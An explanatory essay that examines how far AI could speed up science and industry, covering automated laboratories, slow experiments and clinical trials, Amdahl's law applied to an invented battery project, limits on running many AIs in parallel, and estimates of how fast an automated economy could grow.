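An AI that relies on people to run its experiments has to wait while they do the lab work, and while they sleep. Robots can remove much of this delay. In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool reported that a robot moving around an ordinary laboratory had carried out 688 experiments in eight days, looking for a catalyst that uses light to release hydrogen from water. It found mixtures about six times more active than the ones it started with.

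In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory attempted the harder task of making materials that calculations had predicted. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software interpreted X-ray measurements of the results. The team reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials, because the software had misread many of the X-ray patterns and some products were already known. The robots worked quickly, but a single error in interpreting results can spoil many experiments.

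In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and had it look for cheaper ways of making proteins outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in only six rounds, averaging about 6,000 per round, and cut the cost by 40%. People couldn't easily have prepared so many by hand. But each round still had to finish before the AI could use its results to plan the next.

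Investors are now paying for laboratories whose main product is data for AI. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, announced $300 million of funding in September 2025 to build laboratories where robots make and test materials and an AI learns from the results. Lila Sciences is building automated laboratories for biology and chemistry as well as materials. These companies' plans imply that existing data are not enough, as Timothy B. Lee argues, and that people can now collect new data much faster than before. The funding shows what investors expect, but it is not yet evidence that the method works.

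Much of the delay in a laboratory comes from logistics and approvals rather than the speed of nature. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes Capable, a company that set out to discover drugs faster with AI. It built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman attributes its speed to these changes and not to the AI. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that decades of progress in biology can fit into a few years only if people get much better at running experiments quickly and collecting good data.

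A superintelligence could presumably reorganise a laboratory too, and would think of improvements that Capable didn't. How much this helps depends on which steps of the experiment take the most time. If robots assemble test cells in one day instead of two weeks, a study that then cycles the cells for six months finishes only about 7% sooner.

### Tests that stay slow

Some tests are slow because they measure slow changes. Heat speeds up many chemical reactions, but living things tolerate little of it. As Kelly pointed out, intelligence doesn't speed up their metabolism. Mice live for two or three years, so testing whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long. An AI could use fruit flies, which live for a couple of months, but it would learn less about people.

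Detecting rare failures takes many trials. Suppose a battery developer makes 20,000 cells and none of them catches fire. By the same rule that applied to simulators, this gives 95% confidence that the risk per cell is below 3 ÷ 20,000. If each car has 100 cells, as many as one car in 67 could still catch fire. Showing that the risk is below one car in 100,000 would take 30 million cells without a fire. These trials can run in parallel, but only once there is a factory to make the cells. Developers instead try to start fires by piercing cells with nails or short-circuiting them, then infer the everyday risk from the results. This works best for causes they have thought of.

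Other experiments have to wait for earlier results. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* therefore limits its claim about parallel testing to experiments that don't depend on a long chain of earlier ones. An AI could partly get around this limit by running every possible follow-up in advance. If each experiment can lead to any of ten follow-ups, depending on its result, then running five rounds at once takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 experiments instead of five. That may be worthwhile with droplets in an automated laboratory, but it is hopeless with battery packs. The AI must also be able to list the possible results beforehand, so it would miss a surprise such as the Dalhousie tape.

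### Clinical trials

Drug trials have all these difficulties. They track slow changes in living people, some side effects are rare, and later phases depend on earlier ones. OpenAI says the trials take nearly 7.5 years on average to complete, and that the cost of developing drugs roughly doubles every nine years.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows that thinking can take up very little of the time needed to develop a new technology. Moderna settled on the design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Faster thinking could have saved at most two days of that design work, though the design also relied on years of research into related viruses, which a superintelligence might have shortened.

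The best-known forecast of fast progress in medicine is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He expects powerful AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He means AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He doesn't think it could simply calculate the answers, so he expects it to work as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots and people to carry them out, and invents new ways to measure the results.

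His main evidence is that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology and that people often make them later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. He thinks many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AIs could pursue them in parallel. As with the hot-air balloon, the delay shows that ideas were lacking, but it is weaker evidence about the tests that follow an idea.

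Amodei does allow for those tests, since he thinks experiments and hardware need some "irreducible" number of rounds, each with its own delay. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. Both imply progress about a hundred times faster than now, or somewhat more, but the longer period leaves time for several rounds of experiments, with a lot of work done in parallel in each.

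He blames much of the length of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes many patients. He thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for a very good drug, and that even the COVID vaccines should have taken about two months instead of nine. Two months would have required different rules as well as a good vaccine. Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart, and regulators wanted at least half the volunteers to have two months of follow-up after the second dose. Infecting volunteers on purpose would have been quicker. British researchers exposed 36 young adults to the virus in 2021, but vaccines were already in use by then.

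Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Osteoporosis has an unusually good animal model, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause. Nearly 84% of final-phase osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Yet these trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because researchers must wait for enough patients to break a bone. Only two candidate drugs for osteoporosis remain in late-stage development.

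Teslo is right that being confident in a drug doesn't make bones break sooner. But a drug that works much better does need a smaller trial. For an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, a standard formula gives:

fractures needed ≈ 31 ÷ (ln h)²

where h is the fracture rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. A drug that prevents 30% of fractures needs about 250 of them for a clear result, whereas one that prevents 80% needs about a dozen. If 2% of untreated patients have a fracture each year, that means following about 14,500 people for a year in one case and 1,000 in the other. This supports Amodei, provided that AI can find drugs that good.

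The smaller trial would show much less about safety. Only 500 of its 1,000 patients would take the drug, so a side effect that none of them had could still affect one patient in 170. The trial also wouldn't show what the drug does in the third year of use. Amodei's one-year trial is therefore more plausible for a serious disease that kills quickly, where patients would accept such risks, than for a pill that healthy people take for decades.

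Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait with a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. Like the first 100 charges in the battery experiment, it stands in for a longer test and can mislead. In a four-year trial that ended around 1990, fluoride raised bone density in women's spines by 35%, but the women had no fewer spinal fractures and more fractures elsewhere. The new bone was apparently weaker. Other drugs make bone both denser and stronger, and Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density as an endpoint for trials. She attributes the delay mainly to scattered data, poor funding and a slow approval process. An AI could analyse the data quickly if the companies that own it agreed to share it.

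Drugs against ageing depend on surrogates most of all, because a trial that waits for people to die takes decades. Amodei suggests that lifespan could double, and guesses that the most important requirement is a reliable biological measure of ageing that stays accurate when researchers design drugs to improve people's scores on it. Researchers would need long-term records to show that any measure stays accurate in this way.

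In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan expect these limits to hold. They contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. They see "hard limits" on how fast AI can gain knowledge that requires experiments on people, from drug testing to economic policy, and doubt that societies will or should expand such experiments quickly.

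In September 2025 they restated their position in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a post about another of their essays, complains that the essay discusses only AI like that of July 2025. The objection doesn't apply to their point about drug trials, because a smarter AI would still have to wait for results from patients.

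Amodei accepts most of this for the short run, but he expects intelligence to find ways around the limits over time, such as better laboratory models of disease, better-designed trials, or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. Kapoor and Narayanan are partly making a recommendation, and a society in a hurry could ignore it. During the pandemic, tens of thousands of people volunteered for vaccine trials within months. Teslo also wants faster trials, but thinks they require reform more than intelligence. She reports, from informal interviews with people in the industry, that early trials start about twice as fast in Australia as in the United States, because an ethics committee can approve most of them without the regulator's prior permission.

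Amodei has since put more weight on regulation. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, he worried that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval process could handle them. He wanted regulators to rely less on procedures designed for drugs that barely work. His forecast has hardly changed. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that in September he still expected AI to help cure most diseases within five to ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* reports that he made a similar prediction in a November video for investors considering Anthropic's shares, whom he has an obvious interest in persuading.

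Anthropic is also looking for drugs. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes work with six organisations and programmes of its own, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. It will take years to learn how well the resulting drugs work in patients. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* similarly notes that the first human trials of cancer vaccines that people have credited to AI began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

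If trials keep taking seven and a half years, ten years is enough time for one complete attempt at a drug and a third of the next. If trials took one year, there would be time for ten attempts, each drawing on what the previous ones showed in people. Amodei's forecast requires trial times much closer to one year, at least for diseases that the first good idea doesn't cure.

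## Estimating the time that remains, including construction

In the shopping trip from the If Anyone Builds It supplement, a car ten times faster than a horse cuts three hours to an hour and twelve minutes. This is an example of Amdahl's law. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share, and the same reasoning applies to any job. If a share p of the job goes s times faster, then:

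speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

For the shopping trip, p is two-thirds and s is 10, so the speed-up is 2.5. However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), which here is 3. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the law to science. If AI made 40% of the work 90 times faster, the work as a whole would go only about 65% faster, and an infinitely fast AI would raise that to 67%.

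### A five-year battery project

To use the law, someone has to estimate how much of a project's time each kind of work takes. As an invented example, suppose that a new cell would take people 60 months, with the steps done one after another: 24 months of thinking, 18 of tests that simulation can replace, 12 of tests that it can't, and 6 of construction.

| What changes | Time remaining | Speed-up |
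|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 months | 1 |
| Thinking goes 1,000 times faster | 36 months | 1.7 |
| Thinking and the replaceable tests go 1,000 times faster | 18 months | 3.3 |
| The same, and the other tests and construction take half as long | 9 months | 6.6 |
| Thinking and all the tests go 1,000 times faster, but construction still takes 6 months | 6 months | About 10 |

In the third row, the thinking and the simulations together take about 31 hours, so making the computer another thousand times faster would save little more than a day. Halving the time spent on slow tests and construction would save nine months.

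The estimate also depends heavily on how many of the 30 months of tests simulation can replace. If it can replace only 9, the third row becomes 27 months instead of 18. A forecaster can therefore improve the estimate more by studying the list of tests than by studying how fast the AI thinks.

Real projects can overlap some of these steps. If the company builds its production line during the 12 months of slow tests, the 18 months in the third row become 12. Vaccine makers did something similar in 2020, when they started producing doses before their trials had finished. The company would lose the money it spent on the line if the cell then failed the tests.

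Amdahl's law also treats p as fixed. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The share and the productivity are much like p and s. A bottleneck is strong if extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another, and Amdahl's law assumes the strongest kind. An AI that uses its extra thinking to devise a shorter ageing test weakens the bottleneck a little.

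Some economists expect AIs to keep raising p. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AIs take over new tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. Under Amdahl's law, raising p from 90% to 99% increases the largest possible speed-up from 10 to 100. But p rises for the battery only when the AI finds a way to replace or shorten another slow test, and a model of the whole economy can't show whether it will.

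### When the first design fails

All the times in the table assume that the battery works the first time. If each simulated design has a probability q of working when someone builds it, the average number of build-test cycles is:

cycles needed = 1 ÷ q

Suppose that a failure sends the AI back through the nine months in the fourth row. The project then takes 10 months on average if q is 0.9, and 90 months if q is 0.1, which is longer than people would have needed for a design that worked the first time. Individual projects would also vary widely. With q at 0.1, about half would succeed within seven attempts, but a third would still have no working battery after ten attempts.

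This is too pessimistic, because the formula leaves out what the AI would learn from its failures. A real failure usually shows where the simulation was wrong, so the next design has a better chance. If each failure doubled q, from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%, and the fifth attempt was certain to work, the AI would need about three attempts on average, or 28 months. Chip designers seem to learn this way. Siemens' 2026 survey found a first-time success rate of 5%, down from 14.4% in 2024. Without such learning, a 5% rate would mean about twenty attempts per chip, but even the large chipmakers that plan for respins allow for about four.

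The AI could also build several designs in each cycle. If it builds ten, each with an independent 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one works, and the average project takes 14 months. If the simulator omits a reaction that ruins all ten, the cycle fails, but the AI learns of the reaction and can correct every later design.

This assumes that a bad design fails within the nine months. If a fault appears only after three years on the road, the AI has to either wait three years to learn from it or find a test that reveals it sooner.

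### How many AIs can work at once

A superintelligence could run as millions of copies, but it is unclear how much the extra copies would help. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) criticises the usual economic models of automated research for assuming that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are.

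Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, distinguishes between producing goods and producing ideas. Two identical factories make twice as many batteries as one, but two teams that produce the same blueprint achieve no more than one. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and then combine the results. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

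He calls the tools for dividing and combining work "parallelization technology". In his model, research depends on whichever is scarcer:

effective research = the smaller of (research effort available, research effort the tools can use)

Suppose a company has a million AIs but can keep only 10,000 of them busy on different useful tasks. Another million AIs would add nothing, but better software for coordinating them might add a lot. Trammell's example of such software is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project.

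Trammell gives two reasons why even AI research can't be divided perfectly. One is serial depth, since extra computers don't shorten a sequence in which each experiment depends on the last one's result. The other is coordination, because the AIs have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. He thinks coordination may be much easier for AIs than for people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. But today's copies also share biases, and he suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than it did with Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

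The AIs also cannot avoid the sequence by trying everything at once. Trammell considers an AI model with ten trillion parameters, each of which can take only two values. There are 2 to the power of ten trillion such models. With today's storage technology, a device that held them all would be far too big for light to have crossed since the Big Bang.

In this model, the pace of progress after AIs take over research depends on how fast the tools improve. If the tools improve at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly than those inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress accelerates more gradually. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

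Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these will happen. He notes that researchers have barely studied the question, and proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. His limit applies mainly to adding more AIs, so AIs could still speed up research by getting better at choosing experiments.

He mentions in passing that a sufficiently accurate simulator of the robot factory's production line would allow parallel testing. Engineers can try only one layout at a time on a real line, but a thousand AIs could each try a different one in a simulator, so that only the best gets built. This is an important advantage because it would save time even if the simulator ran no faster than the factory.

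Someone still has to validate the simulator, which involves its own steps that must be done one after another. Each comparison with a real production line might take only days, so simulating the line is a more promising use than simulating the battery's ageing.

### Building the production line

The six months of construction in the example would be fast for a new factory. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that a robot factory takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine regardless of cost, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. In the West, converting an existing plant can be quicker than building a new one. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric cars. These estimates assume human managers and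 workers, but Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggests that robot crews working day and night could finish the structures in three to six months.

Some construction has to come before the tests, because later samples of a cell are made on at least a pilot line and can have faults that hand-made laboratory cells don't.

The line also has to achieve a high enough yield, the share of cells that pass inspection. Factorial Energy, which develops solid-state batteries, puts typical yields at about 50% in early research, and says that a pilot line needs 70% to 80% and a large factory at least 90% to break even. Fraunhofer FFB, a German battery-production research centre, reports in *New white paper published* that factories commonly scrap 15% to 30% of their cells in the first few years and still scrap about 10% after five. Each percentage point of scrap costs around ten million euros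 a year. Even experienced manufacturers struggle to meet their production targets, according to the white paper, *Mastering Ramp-up of Battery Production* (2024).

Yields are low partly because small losses compound. If cells go through 30 production steps and each step ruins 1% of them, the factory scraps 26%. To scrap only 10%, the factory would have to cut the average loss to about one cell in 300 per step.

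A superintelligence could probably raise yields much faster than people. A large factory makes thousands of cells a day, many faults show up immediately, and the AI could study every cell. But factories often store new cells for up to three weeks after their first charge to find the ones that lose voltage through a tiny internal short circuit. If the AI needed ten rounds of changes to fix such a fault, and each round depended on the last, it would have to wait about 30 weeks.

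The problem is worse for larger cells. *The company that just opened America's newest battery plant ...* (Popa, 2026) reports that LG Energy Solution considers large cells the hard part of solid-state batteries and expects them in smartphones long before cars. Random defects may be one reason. If 2% of phone-sized cells have a fatal defect, about 45% of cells with thirty times the area will have at least one.

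Other manufacturers are more optimistic. Samsung SDI plans to start mass production of solid-state cells in South Korea in the second half of 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Samsung SDI to Start Mass Production of All-Solid-State Batteries in 2027* (2026). CATL told investors that it expects only small-scale production by then, according to Gasgoo's *CATL* (2026). Hawkins found that companies have often had to move such dates.

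A finished factory also needs supplies. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes enough cameras, bearings and batteries for far more robots than it builds today, but that a shortage of precision gears would limit humanoids to about 500,000 a year. That is still 30 times the output of 2025, and they expect gear makers to expand. Similarly, if a new battery's electrolyte contains a compound that chemical companies make only by the kilogram, somebody has to build a plant for that compound too, though builders can work on it and the battery factory at the same time.

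The American synthetic rubber industry is a useful comparison because chemists had workable recipes before the United States entered the Second World War. Denain and Rivière say building the industry from almost nothing still took four years, even with enormous government funding and wartime urgency. Output grew more than fourfold each year, which is extremely fast for heavy industry. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing about self-driving taxis, considers it "orders of magnitude harder" to make something work at scale than for the first few dozen customers.

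### How fast an automated economy could grow

The AIs might not have to accept today's construction times, because robots could build factories that make more robots. Damon Binder, whose solar study Denain and Ho cite, has made the most detailed estimates of how fast this could happen. His main calculation uses US government records of what each industry buys from the others. It assumes that robots and computers replace all human workers and that almost all output goes into building more capacity, and finds that production could double in about a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* accounts for each industry's construction and equipment delays separately, and still gives a doubling time of about a year.

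This calculation uses the production methods of 2017, so it assumes no new technology beyond the AIs and robots. The solar estimate, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, does depend on new designs. It starts from the energy payback time, the time a power system takes to generate as much energy as was used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than they repay the energy used to make them.

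Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive for decades outdoors. Binder instead designs a thin plastic film that needs to last only a year. It has two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and robots unroll it on the ground and staple it down. Including batteries for the night and a thousand kilometres of power lines, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days.

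He then adds the energy needed to build the factories and the delays in building them. If energy were the only limit, solar capacity could double every 9 to 23 days, depending on the design. The system with batteries would take about a month to double if its factories needed as much equipment as today's. A shortage of something else could make these times longer.

Binder acknowledges that nobody yet makes the light-absorbing layers on a large scale. The batteries also rely on a catalyst that needs to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. The lack of a longer test matters little here, because if the catalyst fails, Binder can use a simpler one and lose a few percentage points of efficiency. Even if the whole system wore out after three months, it would already have produced more than eight times the energy used to build it. The design therefore avoids most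 of the need for a long ageing test, though a car battery that buyers expect to last ten years would still need one.

Growth would be much slower at first. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from today's economy, which has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to build them quickly. With existing production methods, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The estimate in weeks therefore applies to an economy that has already built its robots and redesigned its power system.

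The most serious objection may concern computer chips. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argued that doubling advanced chip production every year could be very hard, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy would need, and that work on new capacity could start earlier to make up for the delays, though he admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail. He also notes in his solar study that robots and chips have longer supply chains than power systems and might hold back growth more.

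Mines are slow to open too, but a three-year wait for new ones doesn't stop an economy from doubling every year. It can start building now the capacity it will need in three years, which is eight times what it needs today. This works only if the builders know what they will need, which is easier to predict for copper than for the ingredients of a battery that nobody has designed.

Binder has a similar answer for work that AIs can't do. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. This is the limit in Amdahl's law again, with p at 95%. The answer doesn't help with slow tests, though, because workers can move to another task but time saved on thinking can't make a battery age faster.

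A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder's work showed that such growth was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. That seems fair, since the calculation assumes full automation and heavy reinvestment. Binder expects competition between countries and companies to make them reinvest most of what they produce. He estimates that output would double every 20 months even if they reinvested only half.

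Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar figure with a rougher method. It divides the growth into three stages. AIs first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and at first double in number roughly every year. Eventually, very small machines might double in days or weeks.

Forethought bases the yearly figure partly on American manufacturing, which produces about half the value of its own equipment and buildings each year. That would imply a doubling time of two years, which better management by AIs could shorten. A second estimate asks how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would do so in five months, but Forethought lengthens this to about a year to allow for building factories.

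*Toward deep automation* calls humanoid robots "needlessly costly, clumsy, and slow" for advanced manufacturing. It cites a robot hand that costs €110,000, which is more than Forethought assumes for an entire robot. But Forethought and Binder both expect more specialised machines to do most of the work eventually, so the objection may affect which machines do the work more than how fast they multiply.

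The forecast that growth will later speed up is less certain. In many industries, costs fall by a predictable amount each time total production doubles. Forethought uses data on this pattern to estimate that the number of robots will double one to five times before the cost of making a robot halves, which would let them multiply twice as fast. If that takes three doublings, and the number of robots at first doubles once a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots then grows 512-fold in just over five years.

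But those costs fell over years or decades, while engineers were also testing new designs and materials. If the savings came mostly from making more units, they should come faster when production grows faster. If they came mostly from tests that take a fixed time, they won't keep up with production that doubles every few months. The records don't separate the effect of production from the effect of testing, so this part of Forethought's forecast depends on the same dispute over testing.

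Forethought bases its estimate for the fastest stage on how quickly living things multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it treats days or weeks as a reasonable limit for machines' doubling time. Denain and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, accept that such examples prove physical things can double very fast, but consider them weak evidence about what AIs could build. A fruit fly grows from existing food and doesn't have to refine metal or make computer chips. Forethought describes its work as a rough research note.

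If growth of this kind did happen, it would also let AIs run more physical experiments. Forethought suggests that some fields may not speed up until such growth begins, because they lack the infrastructure for experiments. The battery developer, for example, could afford more pilot lines and test more designs in each cycle. With a 10% chance of success per design, going from ten to thirty designs per cycle would cut the average project from 14 months to a little over nine. Adding more lines could not bring the average below nine months, because one cycle takes that long.
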